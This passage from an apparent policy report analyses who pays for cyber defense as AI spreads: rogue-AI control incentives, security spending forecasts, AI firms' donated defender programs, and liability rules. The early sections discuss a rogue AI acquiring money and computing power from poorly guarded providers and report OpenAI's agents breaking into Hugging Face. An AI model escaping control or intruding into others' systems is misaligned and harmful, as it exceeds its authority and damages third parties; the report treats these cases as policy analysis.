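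One reply is that executives would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else. This gives them a strong personal reason to prevent one, but a much weaker reason than the world has. If a company's leaders count only the lives of its 10,000 employees, they count about one in 800,000 of the lives at stake. On the curve used for *r*, this would leave them 13.6 units of effort short. That shortfall is much smaller than one might expect from the ratio, but each unit could be very expensive.

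A more practical reply is that a rogue system needs money and computing power, and whoever owns these already has good reason to guard them. Cloud companies watch for customers who don't pay, and banks watch for fraud. These private defenses could stop a weak system before it threatened third parties. Byrnes's worry still applies to a more capable system, which could choose the worst-guarded provider or earn money through ordinary work. The strength of this reply therefore depends on how much more security is needed than owners would pay for anyway.

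Another reason for optimism is that societies spend freely once a danger is obvious, as they did in the pandemic. A disaster caused by a rogue AI might prompt the spending and laws that Byrnes expects to be missing, but this would help only if the first disaster were limited and defenses could be built quickly. Nagaraj and Lee assume that no review can catch an irreversible action in time, so in their model monitoring and emergency responses do nothing against irreversible harm, and only prevention lowers the risk. Waiting for a warning is a bad plan where that assumption is true, but there is more time to react where a reviewer can delay a dangerous action, such as an order for DNA.

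The strongest version of Byrnes's argument assumes only that defense costs more than it is worth to the company and that no government will pay the difference. It can hold even if companies aren't indifferent. Whether these assumptions are true depends on the price of adequate defense, which neither Byrnes nor his critics can yet estimate.

### Who paid for the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In the cases above, the organization with weak defenses was also the main victim. Here, OpenAI would have paid for better control over its agents, but much of the benefit would have gone to Hugging Face. To estimate the ratio *r* for that control, an analyst would treat OpenAI as the buyer and count the costs to Hugging Face and its users as losses to others.

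Hugging Face's costs would include the staff time spent tracing the intrusion, repairing its systems and reassuring customers, along with any lost business. Its users would bear the cost of checking whether the intrusion had affected their own models and data. Few of them would bill anyone for that time, so an estimate could easily miss this cost, even though it could add up to a large sum across many users. OpenAI's costs would include its own investigation, any delay to its work and the harm to its reputation. If OpenAI compensated Hugging Face, voluntarily or under a court order, that amount would move from Hugging Face's costs to OpenAI's and lower the ratio.

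OpenAI is a wealthy company with a reputation to protect, and the victim could find out whose agents they were. Both facts make OpenAI more likely to bear the costs of damage it could have prevented. Neither would hold if the agents had escaped from an unknown developer with $50,000 in the bank, and the victims would have to pay for nearly all of the damage themselves.

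## What the boom in AI security spending covers

An organization that ignores other people's losses may still protect those people well if it has enough to lose itself. Security spending offers some support for this. Gartner, a research company, expects the world to spend $247.5 billion on information security in 2026, up 13.6 percent from the year before, according to Software Strategies Blog. A skeptic could fairly ask why any government should add to that.

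### The case that buyers will pay

AI products account for much of the growth. In May 2026 Gartner (2026) forecast that spending on AI cybersecurity would nearly double, from $25.9 billion in 2025 to $51.3 billion in 2026. Its later forecasts seem to assign about $48.5 billion of that to security products with AI built in, such as programs that watch laptops for signs of an intruder. The other $2.8 billion is for protecting AI systems themselves, which includes controlling how employees use AI tools.

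Security companies' results also point to strong demand. Software Strategies Blog collected the latest quarterly results of 17 listed companies and found median revenue growth of 17.3 percent. Their combined revenue rose to $14.2 billion, from $11.7 billion a year earlier. Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and CrowdStrike account for 61 percent of the increase, though Palo Alto's share includes revenue from CyberArk, which it bought in February. Investors have also put a total of $3.6 billion into ten startups in security for AI agents, more than Gartner expects everyone to spend this year on protecting AI systems.

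The best argument for relying on the market may be that it protects people without their asking. Windows comes with an antivirus program that uses machine learning to recognize malicious files, and Gmail uses it to filter out phishing messages. Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone agree in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that some of what Apple and Google spend on security benefits people who use their devices or run services on their computers. Gartner expects products with AI built in to grow from about a fifth of all security spending in 2026 to more than half in 2030. By then, a small hospital could get AI protection just by renewing its antivirus subscription.

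Gartner doesn't sell security products, but it sells research to the companies that make and buy them. Its estimate for 2026 is also the highest of the three in the blog's comparison. Grand View Research estimates the market for AI in cybersecurity at $39.1 billion, and MarketsandMarkets estimates it at $31.3 billion. By 2030, the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts grows to more than $120 billion. The vendors' revenue is firmer evidence because it comes from sales that have already happened. The weakest figure is the $6 trillion of projected defense spending that Gilman Louie, a venture investor quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Autonomous Cyberattacks Have Arrived, Defense Executives Say* (2026), credits with drawing private money into defense technology. That sum covers the world's armed forces, and Louie's firm invests in the field.

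### How spending can rise while the gap stays open

Software Strategies Blog points out that the AI figures are part of the security budget, not an addition to it. When a supplier adds AI to its antivirus program, the customer's next payment counts as AI spending even if the price and the protection stay the same. Gartner expects spending on security products and services not counted as AI to fall from about $199 billion in 2026 to $168 billion in 2030.

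The total is also growing, but so is the danger. In the earlier example, ten organizations shared a system and each stood to lose $10 million. Suppose AI-enabled attackers can do twice as much damage, raising each organization's potential loss to $20 million. The organization that does the work then increases its effort from 2.30 units to 3.00, which raises its spending by 30 percent. But the social optimum also rises, from 4.61 units to 5.30, so the shortfall is still 2.30 units. Spending could therefore grow more than twice as fast as Gartner forecasts for 2026 without bringing the ten organizations any closer to the optimum.

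Nobody has a good measure of how fast the danger is growing, but buyers don't seem to be raising their spending quickly in response. Gartner's *Forecast* (Upadhyay, Canales et al., 2025) projected spending of $244 billion for 2026. The current forecast is only 1.4 percent higher, after a year in which AI models became much better at finding and exploiting flaws. In its September 2026 update, Gartner raised the growth rate for only one business category, firewalls, because many companies will need new ones to run encryption that quantum computers can't break. Budgets take time to change, so a response to AI may still be coming, but Gartner expects growth to slow to 11.6 percent in 2027.

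Companies also have more technology to protect. Gartner expects total IT spending to rise by 14.2 percent in 2026, to $6.37 trillion, slightly faster than security spending. Much of that increase pays for new data centers. Without data center systems, the rise is about 9 percent, so security's share of ordinary office IT spending is probably growing. In Europe, *NIS Investments 2025*, a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found that security took 9 percent of IT budgets, the same share as the year before. The previous edition, *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2*, had reported a rise of 1.9 percentage points.

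Even a real increase in spending may do little to protect outsiders. Gartner's figures imply that companies spend about $1.10 on protecting AI systems for every $1,000 they spend on AI. That understates the total, since ordinary security products protect AI systems too. But a Gartner survey cited by Software Strategies Blog found that half of organizations had no defined approach to limiting what AI agents can access. A company has more reason to buy a tool that keeps its staff from pasting secrets into a chatbot than one that keeps its agents out of someone else's network.

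The organizations spending the money may also not be the ones that most need better security. *ENISA NIS360 2026*, Paganini's account of another study by the EU agency, concludes that the sectors where preparation matters most have the most left to do. The typical security budget in ENISA's spending survey was €1.5 million, but 83 percent of respondents came from large companies, and a small waterworks may spend far less.

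### Organizations that attackers used to ignore

Murphy and Stone's trailing-edge organizations, which have old software and few security staff, seem to be common. The paper cites a 2025 British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Forty percent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19 percent had trained any staff in security in the previous year.

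Murphy and Stone argue that such companies used to have good reason to bet that attackers would ignore them, because an attack needed a skilled person at nearly every step. Many people with those skills could earn a good living legally, and those who turned to crime risked arrest. Vulnerable companies far outnumbered the people able and willing to attack them.

A made-up example shows how AI could change this. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 5 percent chance of earning a $20,000 ransom, so it brings in $1,000 on average. It takes 20 hours of a criminal's time at $100 an hour, so it costs $2,000 and isn't worth doing. If AI cuts that cost to $150, the attack becomes profitable. The firm could halve the chance of success by installing updates faster, but the attack would still bring in $500 on average. To make it unprofitable, the firm would have to push the chance of success below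 0.75 percent. The cost of criminals' time used to protect the firm for free, and replacing that protection could take much more than a modest increase in its budget.

AI could also let people without technical training carry out attacks, and it could hide clues, such as reused code and working hours, that help investigators identify attackers. It also gives companies less time to install a patch before attackers exploit a flaw. One researcher used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working from published descriptions of the flaws and the software's public revision history. Much stronger models have come out since.

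The newest edition of the British survey, DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), finds some progress. The share of businesses with two-factor authentication rose from 40 to 47 percent, but the share with a two-week update policy only reached 34 percent, and the share providing training stayed at 19 percent. These averages mostly reflect very small firms. Larger firms do much better. In the table, medium businesses have 50 to 249 employees and large ones have 250 or more.

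| Share of UK businesses in the 2026 survey | All | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy to install security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% |
| Two-factor authentication | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| Security training in the past year | 19% | 54% | 84% |
| Some monitoring of systems or users | 48% | 80% | 91% |
| Has adopted AI tools for any purpose | 21% | 39% | 45% |

The last row covers AI of every kind, because the survey didn't measure AI security products separately. In follow-up interviews, most organizations said they didn't use AI for cyber defense. Some of them probably do without knowing, through their antivirus program or email filter. Others were wary of AI. The owner or manager of one small firm wanted AI to have the equivalent of an accountant's qualification before giving it access to the firm's spreadsheets.

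The survey doesn't yet show the wave of attacks that Murphy and Stone predict. The share of businesses that noticed a breach or attempted attack stayed at 43 percent, and the share that reported ransomware fell from 3 percent to 1 percent. Among businesses that had noticed an attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0. These results are only weak evidence against the prediction, because the interviews took place between August and December 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview and similar models, and because firms with poor monitoring may miss attacks.

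A company can have enough money for security and still be vulnerable. Equifax, an American credit agency, had a security executive, an IT department and regular audits. In March 2017 it installed a patch for Apache Struts, free software for building web applications, but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice. Auditors had told the company years earlier to automate its patching and make an accurate list of its systems, but it hadn't finished either job. AI could have helped with the list, but only if someone had made sure the work got done.

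Companies often spend more on security after an attack, so the market might eventually correct itself, but Murphy and Stone doubt that this would happen fast enough. If attackers hit many companies at once, those companies would all try to hire the same few specialists, and replacing old systems could take years. In the meantime, customers and the public would bear some of the losses.

### How protection reaches organizations that spend little

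Falling AI prices help attackers as well as defenders. For defenders, they should help most with checking software for flaws. Programmers want AI that understands code, so the tools improve even if security buyers pay for little of the work. A tool that can check one company's code can also usually check another's. The cost of monitoring a network is harder to reduce because every network is different, and someone has to connect the tool to it and keep it running. A small buyer may also struggle to tell a good product from a bad one, since GAO notes that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging what generative AI can do in attack or defense.

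Managed services let a small organization share a security team with others. In the British survey, 64 percent of small businesses and 70 percent of medium ones used an outside security provider, compared with 42 percent of large ones, which can hire their own staff. Among the smallest businesses, the share rose from 39 to 44 percent in a year. These services work well for monitoring and patching, because one team can watch many clients' networks at night and on weekends. One construction firm's provider looks for flaws and fixes them.

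Gartner reports that a shortage of security workers who understand AI is pushing Australian organizations toward outside security providers, but the providers need these scarce workers too. A provider with access to many clients is also a tempting target, like the software company through which ransomware reached Romania's hospitals.

Platform defaults work best for office computers, email and software that the supplier runs in the cloud, where it can install a patch for every customer at once. The British figures fit this pattern. 81 percent of businesses have malware protection and 74 percent have cloud backups, both of which often come with a product. Update policies and training, which take staff time, are much less common.

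Defaults don't reach much of the older equipment that essential services rely on. One manufacturer told the British interviewers that its machines depend on software too old to meet the government's basic security standard. Murphy and Stone describe a similar problem with Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 in the free encryption library OpenSSL. The fix was simple, and web servers and browsers got it quickly, but owners of industrial control systems had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its own software. If the manufacturer had gone out of business, they never got the fix. A waterworks with twenty-year-old pump controllers could easily be in that position.

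Small customers also put little pressure on suppliers to offer better defaults. Only 22 percent of British businesses overall give security a lot of weight when they buy software, compared with 69 percent of large ones. One medium-sized business bought a customer database that didn't support multi-factor login, even though the person responsible for security had raised the problem.

Large companies sometimes protect everyone by securing shared software they depend on. Google used AI to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a free database program, and it was fixed before the new version came out. This works for finding and fixing flaws in popular software, where one company has enough at stake to do the work for everyone. It doesn't help with a program that only small water companies use, and it doesn't get patches installed. Large companies also don't always secure the software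 they depend on, as the two-year wait for the PHP fix showed. Some donate tools and money, but those gifts don't count as market demand.

### Reading a spending figure

Gartner's spending total for 2026 is $247.5 billion, about $29.6 billion more than for 2025. A total like this is more useful once an analyst removes the spending that doesn't pay for defense and asks who benefits from the rest.

Some of the increase in security spending comes from changes in exchange rates and rising prices. Without the exchange-rate changes, spending grew by 12.7 percent. Assuming that prices in general rose by 3 percent, real growth was about 9.4 percent, or $20.5 billion at 2025 prices. Nobody publishes a reliable price index for security, and real growth could be lower than this because firewall makers have been passing on the higher cost of memory chips.

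The next step is to subtract spending on offensive work, meaning attacks on others. Gartner's total should include little of it, since it covers security software, services and network equipment bought by the organizations that use them. This step would remove nearly all of the $6 trillion that Louie cites, because most of that money pays for soldiers, weapons and other things unrelated to protecting computers.

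The 2026 total consists of roughly $127 billion for software, $94 billion for services and $27 billion for network equipment. Almost all of this buys defenses for the buyer's own use, either private goods, such as a consultant's time, or club goods, such as a subscription to a detection service. A free patch has no paying customer, so the work behind it barely appears in the total. Even a doubling of the total would not show that anyone had paid to maintain shared software such as PHP.

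Finally, the analyst compares each sector's spending with its exposure, meaning the expected losses to everyone without protection, including losses that buyers ignore. Gartner's headline total can't be used for this, but ENISA publishes survey results by sector for the EU. In an invented example, a bank spends €10 million a year against an exposure of €20 million, while a water company spends €100,000 against €5 million, or 2 percent. The bank's spending is 50 percent of its exposure, above Gordon and Loeb's 37 percent ceiling, so a subsidy for it would be hard to justify.

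The water company spends 2 percent, which makes it a better candidate for help. But the low percentage doesn't prove it should spend more, because there may be no security product that works with its old pumps. In that case, a bigger security budget would achieve little until someone paid to develop such a product.

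## What AI companies and large firms provide voluntarily

In 2026 AI companies began giving away some of the protection that small buyers weren't paying for. Most of their donations are credits for using their own AI models, up to a set value. They give much less cash, which recipients can use to pay people.

### The main programs

Anthropic started Project Glasswing, its program for defenders, in April 2026 with 11 outside partners and more than 40 other organizations. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company pledged up to $100 million in credits for Claude Mythos Preview. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security groups, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the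 Apache Software Foundation. Apache is using its share for build systems and security processes, among other things.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in 15 countries to Glasswing, CyberScoop reports. In August it pledged another $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). In October it merged Glasswing into a larger program with three levels of access.

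OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, had about 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces by September 2026. That month, OpenAI pledged $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support for defenders with little money, starting in the United States (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). It wants them to use up the access within six months. Priority groups include waterworks, grid operators, local governments and small banks. A pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat warnings among thousands of American public bodies, will train a first group of defenders. In December, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business offered up to $25 million in credits, enough for 500 customers at $50,000 each (OpenAI, 2026). The credits expire at the end of March 2027.

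Patch the Planet, which OpenAI launched in June with the security firm Trail of Bits, provides open-source projects with engineers as well as AI models. An engineer spends a week on each project, checking what the AI finds and writing patches. Maintainers also get six months of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) lists Python and the data-transfer tool cURL among the first participants.

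The Linux Foundation raised $12.5 million to help maintainers handle security reports and adopt better tools. Help Net Security's *Big tech companies step in to support the open source security ecosystem* lists Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI as donors. GitHub belongs to Microsoft and DeepMind to Google, so five companies gave an average of $2.5 million each. The money goes to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, the same two groups that received Anthropic's $2.5 million, so adding up the pledges could easily count that gift twice.

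### From findings to fixes

Glasswing has produced far more findings than fixes. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that the partners' count came from 33 organizations and that just over 9,300 patches had come out. That is about seven patches for every 100 flaws, though one patch can fix several flaws.

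Open-source projects have been slower to patch flaws. As of May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97, according to company figures quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). By November 2, its public ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this "a staggering failure".

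The comparison by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, is too harsh. Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives a fix rate of 0.6 percent, but the larger number seems to include suspected flaws that Anthropic hasn't yet sent to anyone. In May the total was 23,019, of which maintainers had received only 1,596. The rate is 3 percent if we count only the 7,349 findings that VulnCheck describes as public. The ledger also misses some fixes, because projects sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. Still, 15 recorded fixes in two months is very few.

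Patch the Planet has done better on this measure. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week, engineers submitted 64 proposed code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects. A later tally in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* lists 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. Engineers had written patches for 679 of them, and maintainers had accepted patches for 472, or 23 percent of all the issues. These are the firm's own figures, and projects that apply for help are probably readier to accept patches than most. Still, sending an engineer along with the findings should get more of them fixed.

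Some of the clearest results come from small projects in Europe. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that ENISA found four flaws in software used across EU institutions, and fixes for all four have been published. Poland's cyber response team found six flaws in MikroTik's router software, and MikroTik released fixes. The same post reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, which measures how much it used AI but not whether its networks became safer.

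### cURL and the cost of reading reports

cURL's maintainer used to offer a bug bounty, a cash reward for reporting a real security flaw. He ended it after AI-generated submissions overwhelmed him, Help Net Security reports. A bounty works well when a convincing report takes skill and hours of effort, because few people will spend that long on a false one. With AI, a sender can produce a report in minutes and loses almost nothing if it's wrong.

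Donated AI can add to the reports that maintainers have to review. Anthropic's free OSS Scanner runs its strongest models over open-source code and sends the findings to maintainers who have signed up, without human review. According to VulnCheck, cURL has decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, with nine still undecided. That is a confirmation rate of 24 percent among the reports it has judged. Anthropic claims a rate of 94.2 percent for its findings as a whole.

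cURL is a hard test, since many people have already searched its code, and a report that fails as a vulnerability may still describe an ordinary bug. Results were much better in a review of 27 software projects by ENISA and the EU's cyber response team, which combined several AI models with human experts. Maintainers there confirmed 95 percent of the 88 potential issues they assessed, OpenAI reports.

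Suppose a maintainer takes two hours to check a report. Finding each real flaw then takes just over two hours if 95 percent of reports are genuine, but more than eight if only 24 percent are. A donor that skips the review saves its own staff time but leaves the maintainer with more checking to do.

Accurate reports can also overwhelm a small team. Anthropic reported that by May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of the open-source findings that Mythos Preview rated most serious and judged 90.6 percent of them real. But some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. When the Linux Foundation announced its funding, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, warned that grants alone wouldn't solve the problem. He wanted overworked maintainers to get help sorting and processing the reports.

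Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes serious flaws, starting with reports sent on January 1, 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). It will negotiate longer deadlines for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update. The company says it is shortening the deadline because other people's models increasingly find the same flaws, so keeping them secret protects users less. VulnCheck's figures, which it presents as a criticism, offer some support for this. Findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November, though the duplicates may have built up over a longer period because Anthropic updates its ledger in batches.

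Anthropic promises to include a patch where possible and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports. But a volunteer who receives a free report of a serious flaw will now have only a month before everyone else can read about it.

### An open letter without commitments

On August 27, 2026, more than 100 organizations published an open letter calling for a worldwide surge in cyber defense. According to Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*, the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Visa, Mastercard and several security companies. The full text, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, contains requests to four groups.

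| Group | What the signatories ask it to do |
|---|---|
| Every organization | Make defense an immediate priority for its leaders, fix the riskiest weaknesses and raise security standards for what it buys and builds |
| Security and technology companies | Test defenses against frontier AI, help essential services install AI tools and share information about threats |
| Governments | Fund defense, starting with essential services that lack staff or money, widen access to defensive AI and impose costs on attackers |
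| AI developers | Provide model access, significant funding, training and hands-on help, and make AI agents traceable |

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* notes that the signatories made no specific investments and set no deadlines. OpenAI announced its $1 billion a week later, but nobody else had to match it.

A joint letter could have eased the assurance problem if each signatory had named a sum it would pay once enough others did the same. Many signatories also sell the tools they want governments to fund. Their advice may still be right, but a government that follows it should check how much of its money would go to software and how much to people who can make repairs.

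### Why companies give

Companies contribute to shared defenses partly because they use the same software as everyone else. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which also support much of its own infrastructure, and has committed to scanning any new open-source package it adopts.

Voluntary spending by large AI companies fits Varian's model, in which everyone else free rides on whoever gains the most per dollar spent. A large AI company gains a lot from safer shared software, and it can run its own models at the cost of the computing, while others pay list price. But it will still spend less than is socially optimal, and it has little reason to look for vulnerabilities in software it doesn't use, such as the code that controls pumps at a small waterworks.

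That makes OpenAI's $1 billion harder to explain, since safer waterworks do little to protect OpenAI's own systems. Reputation is one likely reason. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier calls Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and criticizes Anthropic for expecting people to trust its results without seeing the details. Anthropic has since published thousands of findings.

Donors may also be looking for customers. A security team that builds its daily work around donated AI will find it hard to stop using it when the credits expire, and may start paying.

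Giving can also help a company influence regulation. Anthropic (2026) cites Mythos Preview's discoveries and Glasswing when explaining its donation to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards and transparency rules. Glasswing has therefore given Anthropic an argument for the laws it wants, though that doesn't prove Anthropic started it for this purpose. Gifts made for publicity, sales or political influence can reach people the donor doesn't depend on, but they could also stop when attention moves elsewhere.

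### Selling protection against one's own product

Critics can accuse AI developers of selling protection against a danger they help create. Anthropic built a model that can find and exploit software flaws, warned publicly about such models, then offered the model to defenders, at first with free credits and later at list price. CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), by two Georgetown University researchers, argues that AI companies are partly responsible for defending against threats from their own technology.

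The developers can reply that the danger would have come anyway. The flaws were already in the software, and Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skills to its general ability to write code and reason, so any company that improves its models' coding may also improve their hacking. The Georgetown researchers cite early research suggesting that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, may match the leading American models in cybersecurity. If that is true, withholding Mythos Preview from defenders would have denied them a head start without stopping attackers for long.

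This is a good argument for giving defenders the model, but it doesn't settle who should pay. If a developer makes attacks cheaper a year sooner than they otherwise would have been, waterworks everywhere face an extra year of higher risk. Credits that turn into a paid subscription are poor compensation. Cash for repairs would be better, especially if recipients could spend it on a competitor's product or on something other than AI.

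### What a pledge is worth

A donated credit can have a different value for the donor, the recipient and the public. Suppose a waterworks receives $10,000 in credits at list price. The donor will announce a $10,000 gift, though the computing might cost it $3,000 and the waterworks might have paid only $1,000 for it. The benefit to the town could be larger than any of these figures if the credits lead to an important repair, or zero if nobody uses them.

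A few questions help in judging a pledge. The answers here are for OpenAI's $1 billion.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is it cash, or the donor's own product? | Mainly subsidized access to OpenAI's models, with training and support. OpenAI gives no breakdown |
| Is it free to the recipient? | Not necessarily, and OpenAI doesn't state the size of the discount |
| How long will it last? | About six months, to early March 2027 |
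| Who chooses the recipients? | OpenAI, with priority for essential services and others with limited resources |
| Does it pay for repairs? | It includes hands-on help, but OpenAI doesn't say how much |
| How will the donor measure success? | The only target with a date is for using up the access, not for fixing flaws |

OpenAI's target of having $1 billion in credits used within six months may favor the wrong recipients. Meeting it would require organizations to use about $5.5 million in credits a day, and those that can use them fastest already have security staff. OpenAI could meet the target while most small waterworks received very little.

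### Dividing the billion

The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, and the Census Bureau counts about 90,000 local governments. An equal split among these 140,000 bodies would give each about $7,100. Many towns run their own water supply and are counted twice. If every water system belonged to a local government, each share would be about $11,100. But the real average would be lower, because banks, grid operators, nonprofits and open-source maintainers also qualify, and OpenAI plans to include other countries.

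Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI finds 40 real problems at a waterworks, and a technician who costs $75 an hour needs eight hours to test, schedule and complete each repair. The total is 320 hours, or $24,000, more than three times the waterworks' $7,100 share of the pledge. The same work at all 140,000 bodies would cost about $3.4 billion, and they can't pay technicians with access to an AI model. AI could shorten some of the work by drafting and testing fixes, but someone would still have to take the pumps offline.

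An equal split would also waste money, because many plants have the same flaws. Suppose 30 of the 40 problems are in a controller that 500 plants use. The manufacturer spends $600,000 fixing all 30 and releases a single update, which takes each plant eight hours to install. Each plant then has 88 hours of work instead of 320. Including its share of the manufacturer's costs, the total is $7,800 per plant instead of $24,000.

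After attacks on American water systems in 2026, OpenAI concentrated help on the affected states and utilities, offering them up to $1 million in free credits, Daybreak access and technical assistance. OpenAI reports that the recipients' teams used this help to review code, develop patches and confirm that the fixes worked while the water kept running.

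## Liability and mandatory security rules

AI companies decide for themselves how much protection to give away and to whom. A government can instead make companies pay for the harm their weak security causes, or require them to take specific precautions.

Liability makes a company pay for the losses its failures cause other people. In the waterworks example, a second $100,000 of monitoring saved $400,000 a year in total, but only $40,000 of that went to the company. If the company had to compensate the town for every outage, it would save the full $400,000, so it would buy the second $100,000 of monitoring and break even on a third. The government wouldn't need to know which monitoring product works best, because the company would have a reason to find out.

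### Who should be liable

When protection depends on total effort, Varian shows that a single fine is enough. It should fall on whoever can reduce the chance of failure most cheaply, and it should equal everyone else's losses. With two organizations, the liable one has an expected payoff of

v₁P(F) − v₂[1 − P(F)] − c₁x₁

The middle term is the fine, v₂, times the chance of having to pay it. (Varian's paper prints a plus sign there by mistake, but the result is right.) The organization stops when (v₁ + v₂)P′(F) = c₁, which is the condition for the social optimum.

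For the ten organizations that each stood to lose $10 million, the fine would be $90 million. The liable organization would then raise its effort from 2.30 units to the optimal 4.61. At that level the chance of failure would be 1 percent, so it would pay an average of $0.9 million in fines. If the wrong organization were made liable, one that pays $2 million per unit of effort instead of $1 million, it would stop at 3.91 units. Expected loss plus the cost of effort would then be $9.8 million instead of $5.6 million, which is still less than the $12.3 million with no fine.

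The fine could go to the victims as compensation. In Varian's model, this does no harm when security depends on the sum of everyone's effort. The victims stop making an effort, but whoever can provide security at the lowest cost should be doing all the work anyway. In practice, users can usually do something useful, such as installing patches, and full compensation would weaken their incentive to do it.

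In weakest-link cases, requiring one member of a network to compensate the others can weaken security. Suppose a network has ten members, and the one with old equipment must compensate the other nine for any failure. The nine would lose nothing from an attack, so they would stop protecting their own sites, and attackers could enter through any of them. Varian's solution is a negligence rule, under which a member pays for the others' losses only if it falls short of a standard of care set by a court.

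In the network example, the standard would be 1.97 units. The tenth member would spend $9.8 million to meet it and expect to lose another $1.4 million from attacks, for a total of $11.2 million. If it fell just short, it would also be liable for the others' losses, and its expected total would rise to $23.8 million, so it complies. With a standard in place, each member also knows what to expect from the rest, which helps a group that would otherwise get stuck at a lower level of security. But the court has to know everyone's costs and losses to set the standard correctly, and it will often have to guess at them.

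### When skipping a review is negligent

American courts often describe negligence with a test that Judge Learned Hand stated in 1947. A company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

Suppose a flaw in a company's software has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 million of harm, so the expected harm is $500,000. The test requires the company to pay for a $50,000 AI review that would find the flaw, but not for a $2 million review by human experts. Without liability, a company that bears a tenth of the harm would expect to save only $50,000 from the AI review, the same amount the review costs, so it might skip it.

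AI reviews miss some flaws. A review with a 50 percent chance of finding the flaw still passes the test, because it prevents $250,000 of expected harm. The minimum chance needed to pass is 10 percent, but it rises once the cost of checking the results is included. If the review flags 200 possible flaws and an engineer who costs $150 an hour spends two hours checking each one, that adds $60,000. This brings the total to $110,000 before any repairs, so the review needs at least a 22 percent chance of finding the flaw to pass.

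AI can also raise the expected harm in the test. If attackers use the same tools and raise the chance of harm from 1 percent to 5 percent, the expected harm becomes $2.5 million, and even the $2 million human review is worth buying if it is reliable enough.

An old precedent supports raising the legal standard when a cheap precaution becomes available. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the tugboats' owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A court could likewise hold a software company liable for not running AI reviews, even if none of its competitors ran them.

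The main danger is that a court, with hindsight, might blame a company for missing a flaw that no model could find in 2026 but that was easy to find with a model released a year later. The best models are also open only to approved users, and there is no agreed way to evaluate them. These are reasons to define the standard carefully. A court could ask whether the company used a widely available tool when it released the software, repeated the review after major updates, and dealt with the serious findings. It should also treat a failure to look for flaws as carelessness. Otherwise a company might avoid reviews so that there is no record of flaws it knew about and didn't fix.

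### Why software companies have rarely paid

So far, liability has been mostly theoretical for software companies. Healey and colleagues point out that users typically waive a company's liability when they accept its terms of service. Business customers negotiate their contracts but often accept a cap on damages. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines claimed losses of $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that the contract limited its liability to less than $10 million. In 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta pursue much of its claim, but few victims could afford a similar lawsuit.

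People who never signed a contract face another obstacle, because American and English courts generally don't award damages in negligence for purely economic loss, meaning lost money without injury or damage to property. The rule stops one accident from producing endless claims, but it also excludes much of the harm that security failures do to outsiders. If the attackers at Jaguar Land Rover had used a flaw in somebody's program, a parts maker that lost five weeks of orders probably could not have recovered its losses from the programmer.

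Causation is hard to prove as well. A victim has to show which flaw the attackers used, that the software company's carelessness produced it, and that the attackers wouldn't have succeeded some other way. The records may be missing, or the victim may have left a patch uninstalled. The company can also blame the attackers.

### Europe's two laws

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. Regulators can enforce it before anyone is harmed.

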